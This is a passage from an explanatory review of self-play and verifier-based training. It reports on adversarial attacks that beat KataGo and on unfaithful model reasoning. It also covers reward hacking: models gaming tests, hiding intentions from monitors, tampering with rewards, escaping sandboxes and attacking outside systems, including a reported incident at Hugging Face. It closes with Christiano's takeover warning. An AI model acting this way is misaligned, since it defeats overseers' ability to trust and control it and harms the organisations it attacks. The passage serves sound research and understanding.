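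After about 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion weights did in four attempts at each. That comparison favours the small model, which had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes. A comparison with ordinary reinforcement on the same problems is more informative. The guided loop solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement never solved. Even so, a curve fitted to the loop's progress levels off at about 67 per cent of all the problems, some 7 points above the ceiling for ordinary reinforcement.

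Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

- **Without the guide**, the proposer drifted towards long statements that joined several claims with "or". More than 80 per cent of its problems eventually had this form, compared with under 10 per cent of the originals. The solver got more solvable practice problems but solved fewer of the targets. The estimated ceiling fell from 67.1 to 65.5 per cent, a small difference given that the team treats anything below 1.1 points with caution.
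- **Without the guide or the unsolved problems as a starting point**, the proposer still wrote difficult exercises, but the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement.
- **With a proposer that never learned**, as in AlphaProof, the solver soon mastered everything that the proposer tended to write and ran out of useful practice.

In Go, learning to beat a stronger opponent means getting better at the game, but a harder exercise may have nothing to do with what people want the solver to learn. Most of the gain in Bailey and colleagues' loop apparently came from tying the exercises to problems that people had chosen.

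*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* by Chen and Li (2026) treats theorems as points in a network. If the network is well connected, a proposer that moves at random between neighbouring theorems can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. But this number includes pointless theorems, so Chen and Li add a diversity measure to steer the proposer away from artificially complex ones. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead changes the reward in Absolute Zero's loop. A coding task gets a higher reward if training on it would move the model's weights in a similar direction to training on human solutions to 32 mathematics problems. Those solutions therefore still determine which tasks count as useful, even though humans no longer supply the tasks.

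### When the questions are broken

A proposer can also damage training with questions that have no definite answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the filter that admits tasks from the reward for solving them. Their solver predicted the output of Python programs the proposer wrote. The filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

They tried two rewards for the solver. One compared each answer with Python's output. The other ignored Python and measured agreement, so that an answer shared by 12 of 16 attempts earned 12/16. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one value. Before training, accuracy was about 14 per cent in Python and 53 per cent in the artificial language. Afterwards it was, in per cent:

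| Solver's reward | Python, with filter | Python, no filter | Artificial language, with filter | Artificial language, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the true output | 71 | 0.2 | 61 | 50 |
| Agreeing with its other attempts | 67 | 0.2 | 63 | 38 |

Without a filter, the agreement reward led the solver to give the same answer in every attempt, which earns the full reward even if the answer is wrong. Comparison with Python's output failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on rounding or random ordering, so the solver could learn nothing reliable from the "true" output. This could not happen in the artificial language, where the solver stayed near its starting level. Go is like the artificial language in this respect, since every position its rules produce has a definite winner.

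With the filter on, agreement worked almost as well as the true answers. A loop may therefore work with a weak check on its answers if it has a strict check on its questions. But the check on questions also came from running the programs, so Python was still a verifier.

Accuracy was much lower when the filter let through even a small share of failed programs. In one run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5 per cent of the failed programs. By step 450, accuracy was 42 per cent, compared with 67 per cent under the strict filter. The loop with the strict filter also stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mostly because few were of suitable difficulty for the solver.

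R-Zero, a 2025 system, also relies on agreement, treating the solver's most common answer as correct. Its performance peaked early and then declined, according to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a self-training loop can keep going only if each round produces data from which the current model can learn something new, and that better rewards alone won't ensure this. They measure what can be learned with epiplexity, the amount of structure in data that a limited observer can extract, and they limit the observer's number of weights as well as its computing time.

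Suppose a proposer multiplies two prime numbers and asks the solver to find them. For 15, the answer is obvious, so there is little structure to learn and little that looks random. With primes of several hundred digits, the answer is effectively random to the solver, which again learns almost nothing. For numbers in between, such as 8,633 (89 × 97), the solver can still benefit from learning divisibility tests. Liu, Qi and colleagues call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", and it moves as the solver improves.

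The example also shows how a model can set itself problems that it cannot yet solve. Multiplying 89 by 97 takes one step, as does checking a proposed pair of factors, but finding the factors of 8,633 takes a search. The model uses the same weights to set, solve and check the problems, so the loop adds no information in Shannon's sense. It can still use a computation that is easy in one direction to create useful practice in the harder direction.

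Liu, Qi and colleagues tested these ideas on the three kinds of task from Absolute Zero, estimating epiplexity from loss curves. Tasks from stronger proposers contained more learnable information, and induction tasks contained much more than the other two kinds. As the solver grew larger, the estimate first rose and then fell, which they attribute to large models memorising the data instead of learning its patterns. In a second experiment, which followed the loop over several rounds, the learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of growing, the solver got worse, and the proposer's tasks became repetitive.

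They propose three remedies. The proposer and verifier should improve along with the solver, so that the tasks stay just beyond the solver's ability. The model's capacity should grow, through more weights or longer reasoning. And the proposer should look for outside material, such as documents related to the solver's recent failures.

The experiments were small, and although they support the diagnosis, they did not test the remedies. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that learnable information may be useless for the task. The proposer's long "or" statements in Lean, for example, could well have contained plenty of structure. A self-play loop probably needs both a measure of what the solver can learn and a separate reason for the solver to learn it.

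### What could be the verifier outside mathematics and code?

Several projects have looked for other ways to check answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver with a search tool, and *Evolve on Graph* (2026) builds questions from a database of linked facts. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has the proposer write code that can solve each planning problem it poses.

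In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train a judge on pairs of answers for tasks with no such check. They assume, for instance, that an answer assembled from separately solved parts is better than one written in a single pass. This assumption is reasonable but can be wrong for a particular pair, whereas a proof checker tests each proof directly.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose using the world as the verifier. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They expect learning from experience to overtake learning from human data, because the best human data will soon run out and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. They also expect any fixed method of generating synthetic data to produce data that is too easy for an improving system. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000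 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more.

They distinguish *grounded rewards*, which measure the consequences of an action, from people's opinions of the action. An expert who rates health advice will mark down a good plan if they don't see its merits. A grounded reward could instead use the change in the patient's resting heart rate, which doesn't depend on the expert's opinion. A system that only imitated people would also inherit their mistakes. If it were trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, it might explain physical events as the work of spirits, and only experiments could correct it.

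Grounded rewards are much slower and noisier than the result of a game, though. AlphaZero played millions of games of chess within hours, whereas an exercise plan takes weeks to affect someone's heart rate, which also depends on sleep, illness and medication. A low heart rate is also not the same as good health. Silver and Sutton suggest that a network could combine many such signals and adjust the mix based on the user's feedback. Human judgement would then be part of the verifier again, although a little of it might guide a lot of learning.

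Sutton goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with him and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. This objection has little force for Go or Lean, where the rules define everything that matters, but much more for medicine, where a simulated patient responds only in ways its programmers thought of. On Sutton's view, real events would have to serve as the verifier, and the system would have to keep learning for as long as it is in use.

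A third position is that training must still start from the human record. Most of the evidence above fits it. All the language-model loops began with a model trained on human text, and stronger starting models usually gained more. AlphaStar did far worse without human games, though it also lacked AlphaZero's search. Human text may also supply a sense of which problems are worth solving, which no proof checker can. Bailey and colleagues' guide could recognise a clear, natural theorem largely because its model had learned from human mathematics. This position relies on existing verifiers, such as Python and Lean, and on people wherever those don't apply, so it needs no new verifier.

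But results from loops that all began with human text cannot show that human text is necessary. Bailey and colleagues mention a 2024 system by Poesia and others that builds mathematics from axioms alone. Silver is now attempting something far more ambitious at his London company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, describes the approach as reinforcement learning with no pre-training or human data. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion.

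The environment in which the agents learn would then have to serve as the verifier, and it would have to be useful from the start. AlphaZero could learn from random moves because even a random game of chess ends in a result. Random characters almost never form a working program or a proof, so a system without human text needs environments in which unskilled first attempts sometimes succeed.

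## What gets through the filter that should not?

Training strengthens whatever scored well in the situations it covered. Suppose a program gets a reward for reaching a coin in a video game, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Running to the right and looking for the coin earn the same reward, so the scores cannot favour one over the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that learned to run to the right in this situation. It would look competent while the coin stayed at the right-hand end, but not if the coin were moved.

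A weakness can survive training if it causes failures only in situations that training left out. A system can also reach right answers by a different method from the one people assume. If the verifier has a flaw, training rewards outputs that exploit it.

### Beating a superhuman Go program with bad moves

Go should be a safe case, because self-play programs are far better than people and train against an opponent that is always trying to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself. Its search predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network, but it could not see the network's weights.

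The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and used 0.13 per cent of the computation that KataGo's training took. It won by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points, then passing too, which ended the game. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this method completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the corrected program, this time with about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts with over 99 per cent confidence that it will win, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

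| KataGo's simulations a move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so more search helps but is not a practical defence.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its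 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against such programs.

Self-play probably missed the weakness because both sides used the same network. If that network rates a ring as safe, neither copy will try to capture one, so training never reaches the positions that would correct the error.

### Why retraining did not cure it

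From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network with 4,096 simulations a move, still by attacking rings but in a slightly different way.

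Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others, each time training new adversaries against the result:

| Defence | Simulations a move | Best ring adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, up to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with more positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
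| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence made attacks on KataGo require more computation but did not prevent them. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With a little search, each version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had faced. But the last adversary in the series, which used about a quarter as much computation as the defence, won 42 per cent of its games. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary without exposing it to the intermediate versions. It won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations a move, but only 4 per cent when KataGo used 4,096.

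The last row of the table shows the result of testing one possible explanation. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer suggested that it had learned a local way to judge whether a group is alive, which fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a professional-level program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant points directly, but it had the same weakness. They think self-play training is the most likely remaining cause, though they don't rule out that another network design would help.

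The rings in the new attacks differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences minor and can defend against every variant in much the same way, but practice against one variant did not reliably protect KataGo from the next. In a completely different attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids, but it still lost 91 per cent of games to this attack at 512 simulations a move.

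Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider set of opponents, perhaps with a population of players like AlphaStar's league. Finding attacks is the bottleneck, since it took 18 times as much computation as defending against them in the nine-round experiment. They did not test whether a league would discover the ring attack by itself.

### Right answers without the reasoning

A system can also succeed for the wrong reason in situations that training covers well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Its accuracy on scans from the familiar hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

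RLVR usually scores only a language model's final answer, so the reasoning the model writes out may be unsound or play no part in producing that answer. Language models can therefore be harder to check than their written reasoning makes them seem. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures to find out how often models depend on what they write.

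*Causal importance* measures whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p_k that it gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and at most 1 when measured in bits. Suppose the model finally gives its answer a probability of 95 per cent. If the probability was 95 per cent before the reasoning began and never changed, the score is 0. If it was 5 per cent for the first half of the reasoning and 95 per cent afterwards, the score is about 0.36.

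*Sufficiency* measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, then ask another language model to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two attempts agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

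Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on 40 tasks, including geometry, small logic puzzles and operations on grids of numbers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the answer was largely fixed before the model began reasoning. On one task that involved rotating and cropping grids, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids.

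They then trained a model to answer directly, without any reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, it did about as well as the model trained to reason, with accuracy 5 percentage points higher on average. On tasks where either measure was high, the model trained to reason did 18 points better. The written reasoning therefore helped a lot on some tasks and apparently not at all on others, and a user could not tell which were which from accuracy alone.

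These results come from small models, and neither measure tests whether the reasoning is logically valid. A model could depend heavily on a bad argument that would also lead a reader to the same answer. But low scores show that the reasoning is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, and therefore to when the model might fail.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies, and both helped. In the first, the model imitated a stronger model's worked explanations before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, 64 explanations per task raised causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65. With 512 explanations, sufficiency reached about 0.75. Accuracy also rose, from about 30 per cent to between 50 and 63 per cent with the larger sets of explanations.

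The other remedy, adding one of the measures to the reward, improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could have scored well on sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers checked the results with a stricter version of the measure that removes any restatement of the question. Most process checks need a similar precaution, because once a check contributes to the reward, training also favours reasoning that passes it without having the quality it is meant to measure.

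### How a flawed verifier selects for cheating

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose a model writes programs and receives a reward of 1 when a program passes a suite of tests and 0 when it fails. In 99 per cent of attempts, the model tries to solve the task and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. In the other 1 per cent, it exploits a flaw that makes the tests pass whatever the program does. The average reward is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.307. Measured against that average, the exploit has an advantage of about +0.69, and honest attempts have an average advantage of −0.007.

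Under the replicator equation, the exploit makes up half of all attempts after about 6.6 units of time. By then, the share of attempts that pass the tests has risen from 31 to 65 per cent, while the share that solve the task has fallen from 30 to 15 per cent. A developer who looked only at the test results would think the model had become about twice as competent.

If honest attempts succeeded 95 per cent of the time, the exploit would need about 92 units to reach half of all attempts. Cheating therefore spreads fastest on tasks that are too hard for the model. If a task is impossible, honest attempts never earn a reward, so training can reinforce only the exploit. This fits Rogero's finding that models that do not cheat on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

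The flaw that gets through can be innocent. OpenAI wanted one of its models to have a "nerdy" personality and trained it with a reward model that happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. According to Rogero, the company then trained new models on text from that model, and several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often.

Measured competence can also be misleading. Rogero cites an analysis by the coding company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. An AI auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had found a known solution instead of working one out. Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably prevent this. In a 2025 test by the evaluation organisation METR, a model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts under the original prompt, 70 per cent when told not to "reward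 hack", and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that reward hacking follows from training capable models on an imperfect measure of success, and that better exploration and credit assignment may not be enough to solve it. An algorithm that explores more thoroughly may find the flaw in the measure sooner.

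### From exploiting a test to pursuing the grade

A model may learn one narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, or a general tendency to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call the general tendency *reward-seeking*. To measure it, they trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's texts, graders reward Python code in style A, while OpenAI's leadership prefers style B. In the second copy's texts, these preferences are reversed. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy uses style A minus how often the second does. If the first uses it 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

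They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gap between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. The measurement also worked on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack. Its gap on one coding style was 33 points before that training and 86 after.

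The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish the task without it. In the late version of o3, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it had learned about the grader than it did in the early version.

Rogero reports that in a November 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

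In the second study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be exploitable. They think ordinary training might plausibly produce a similar model without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. The version they started from never made unauthorised attacks.

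When no grader was apparent, however, the model behaved well, and the team found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code also praised Hitler and gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. The newer model normally refused to help with a terrorist plot, but would help if its instructions said it was being graded. Reward hacking can affect behaviour far beyond the original tasks, but how far differed between these experiments, which used different models and kinds of training.

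A real incident in July 2026 resembled the simulations. OpenAI models under test escaped their restricted environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the tests. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 copies of the models exchanged messages and that some 700 joined the attack. Qi and colleagues tentatively consider it plausible that reward hacking in training contributes to such incidents.

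In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, treated the incident as a warning. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would be in control and people could no longer stop them. According to the introduction to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

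The experiments above support this account of training much more directly than they support the forecast. Even on Christiano's reading, the models in the July incident did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over, and the model that Qi and colleagues trained did not seek reward beyond the task at hand. Christiano said he had no quantitative model of the risk and that any figure would be a subjective opinion.

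### What better checks have achieved

The most direct remedy is to fix the verifier. According to Rogero, sources generally agree that this reduces reward hacking, though models often try another exploit when developers fix one. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward bad behaviour, but warns that this gets harder as models improve.

The newest models cheat less on at least one benchmark. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan for 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, and several other developers' models cheated more than 10 per cent of the time. Even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that met 100 such opportunities would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating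 at least once, if the opportunities were independent.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11 per cent, and the next-best model had 39 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Grok reached 78 per cent.

Checks on the process catch some cheating that checks on the result miss. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, models gave an explicit reason for the exploit, which a monitor could read, in 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes. But National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found models often cheated in its security tests without mentioning it in their reasoning. When the institute asked them afterwards, they admitted the behaviour and described it as wrong less than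 half the time.

Using the monitor's verdict as part of the reward can make the monitor less useful, because training then favours attempts that cheat without saying so as well as honest ones. Rogero cites a 2025 experiment in which models trained this way hid their intentions and continued to exploit the tests.

Another remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which researchers tell the model during training that it may exploit flaws. In Anthropic's 2025 study, this limited the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour better than reinforcement learning from human feedback did. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission is still following instructions, so training does not reinforce disobedience along with the exploit. Rogero notes that researchers poorly understand why it works and have found gaps in its protection.

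Højmark and colleagues explain why it is difficult to test a finished model. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour will also score well on behavioural tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release did not reveal how serious the problem was in models later involved in security incidents. It has since added tests that target such behaviour directly, including a security exercise that a deliberate configuration error makes impossible to solve by permitted means.

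## What form does the knowledge take inside the network?

Researchers can't work out how a network reaches its answers by reading its millions of weights, so they mostly study *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next while the network processes a particular input.

### Reading a concept and changing it

A *probe* tests whether a simple function can read a concept off the activations. For a concept such as king safety, researchers collect many chess positions, calculate the king-safety score of each, and record the activations z in one layer of the network. They then fit the weights w and the constant b of the formula

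predicted score = w·z + b

and test it on new positions. A common measure of success is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 4 and the probe gives 1, r² is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

A high r² proves little by itself. The probe may have computed the concept itself, so researchers also train probes on the raw input or on a network with random weights. The network may contain the information without using it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the concept, such as the number of enemy pieces near the king.

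In an *intervention*, researchers change some activations, let the rest of the network run as usual, and check whether the output changes. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two similar inputs and copy selected activations from one run into the other. If this changes the network's move, later layers must have used something in those activations. Interventions can mislead too, because they may put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

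### When human chess concepts appear in AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its network could easily have lacked human concepts. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the network for more than a hundred of these concepts at many points during a million-step training run. The concepts ranged from simple features, such as having both bishops, to the total score that Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, gives a position.

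Many concepts were easier to read from the network's inner layers than from its input. After 64,000 steps, a probe could predict Stockfish's total score from the middle layers with an r² above 0.75. The researchers also checked which concepts best predicted the network's own forecasts of the result, which gives a rough timetable:

| Training steps | Development |
|---|---|
| From about 16,000 | Forecasts start to depend on material, meaning which pieces each side has |
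| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard opening moves become common |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility start to matter |
| About 128,000 | The values of the pieces settle close to the textbook ones |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a member of the team, reached similar conclusions from the games before he saw these measurements. He thought the 16,000-step version misjudged exchanges of pieces, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

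AlphaZero's network had evidently learned to look ahead a little on its own. In the 12 most extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation formula can ignore such captures because its search will find them, whereas AlphaZero's network often has to evaluate a position halfway through an exchange. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move.

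AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those of human players. Nearly all recorded human games from before 1800 start with the same move, and players tried a wider range later. AlphaZero started with all twenty first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Chance also influenced what it learned. In four training runs that differed only in their random numbers, two versions came to prefer one reply to the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, and two preferred another. Chess theorists regard the two replies as about equally good.

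McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show correlation, not causation. Some concepts are also hard to test by intervention because they depend on one another. For example, if moving a queen would expose its own king to check, changing one fact about the position also changes others.

### Concepts from outside human play

Searching for known concepts cannot reveal unknown ones, so Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, compared what AlphaZero's network encodes in its own games with what it encodes in human games. They found features that occur only in AlphaZero's games. They used versions of the network from different stages of training to pick out complex positions, extracted candidate concepts from those positions, and chose example positions to illustrate each concept.

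Four of the world's top grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, so humans seem able to learn at least some of what AlphaZero knows beyond human practice. But each score is based on only a few puzzles, and the smallest gain could easily be luck. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the test.

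### Looking ahead without a search

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used interventions to find out how far a network can look ahead by itself. They studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open program similar to AlphaZero, with its search switched off. The network has 109 million weights and processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a token, so researchers can examine the activations for each square separately.

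They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead to the checkmate, the activations for h4 should affect that choice even though the rook is not there yet.

Patching the square of the player's second move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most sensitive of the squares not directly involved, the equivalent cut was only to about 37 per cent. The team also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to that of the first through a single number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect equivalent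 to a fall from 50 to 18 per cent or lower. A probe could identify the square of the later move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

The evidence applies to difficult tactical puzzles with one best line, and the network may well handle quieter positions by rules of thumb. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. When a position had two promising lines, disturbing the squares of one often made the network choose the other, which suggests it considers alternatives. Cruz's probes could also detect the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect, so the probes alone might have made those squares seem too important.

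### Finding the right move and then dropping it

Even a mechanism that affects the output may not determine it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network by skipping its later layers and converting the activations at each stage directly into a move. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the complete network played a different one.

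The look-ahead mechanism was working in the forgotten puzzles too. In 97 per cent of them, the network predicted a better result after the right move than after the move it chose. Most of the forgotten solutions were sacrifices, and the network usually played quiet moves instead. The later layers also put more weight on safety than the earlier ones. When the researchers changed the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

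The training procedure did not require this caution. Leela's network learns to match the results of a search, and on these puzzles the search made 93 per cent of its visits, on average, to the right move. Sandmann and colleagues think safe play is a sensible habit in the positions the network trained on, but the habit carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. The last layer is useful overall, since removing it lowered the network's rating from 2,268 to 1,670.

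Language models have a similar problem. Sandmann and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's middle layers contained the right answer but its late layers replaced it, either because the prompt included false examples or because the model deferred to the user.

Language models also show some evidence of looking ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies choices such as "a" or "an", "is" or "are", and the Spanish articles "el" and "la". To write "an" before "accountant", a model needs some information about the noun before writing it. According to the paper, this ability to plan increases with model size. Looking one word ahead is much simpler than foreseeing a checkmate, but the models learned to do it from text alone.

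### A board that nobody showed the model

Leela receives the position as input, but a model that reads only a list of moves has to infer it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on game records from Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over their opponent's. The model received only the sequence of moves, with no board or rules, and learned to produce moves that were almost always legal.

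*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy to explain the question this raises. Suppose a crow outside your window listens to your Othello games and starts calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. You find two kinds of seed on the windowsill, laid out exactly like the discs on your board. The crow is apparently keeping track of the game. If you swap a seed and the next call fits the altered layout, you know the crow uses the seeds to choose its calls.

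Li and colleagues trained a probe that could read the state of the board from the model's activations, and when they altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Only a complex probe worked well, however, so the probe might have been working out much of the board state itself. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. A simple probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" worked well, so the earlier simple probes had failed because they looked for disc colour.

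In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Othello models use this board when they learn something new. They gave trained models a few examples of new tasks that depended only on the position, then checked whether the models treated identical positions alike and told different ones apart. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical positions alike, no better than the same network without any Othello training. It scored 0.62 for telling different positions apart, while the untrained network scored 0.84.

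The models tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, its drawings often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on the drawn board usually matched those on the real one. The model had recovered as much of the board as its original task required. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which showed that a model uses its internal board to predict moves. They did not show that the board is complete or that the model will use it for anything else.

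### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models with about 6 to 70 billion weights answer short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They found that the models had neither memorised the answers nor learned a general procedure, such as subtracting column by column.

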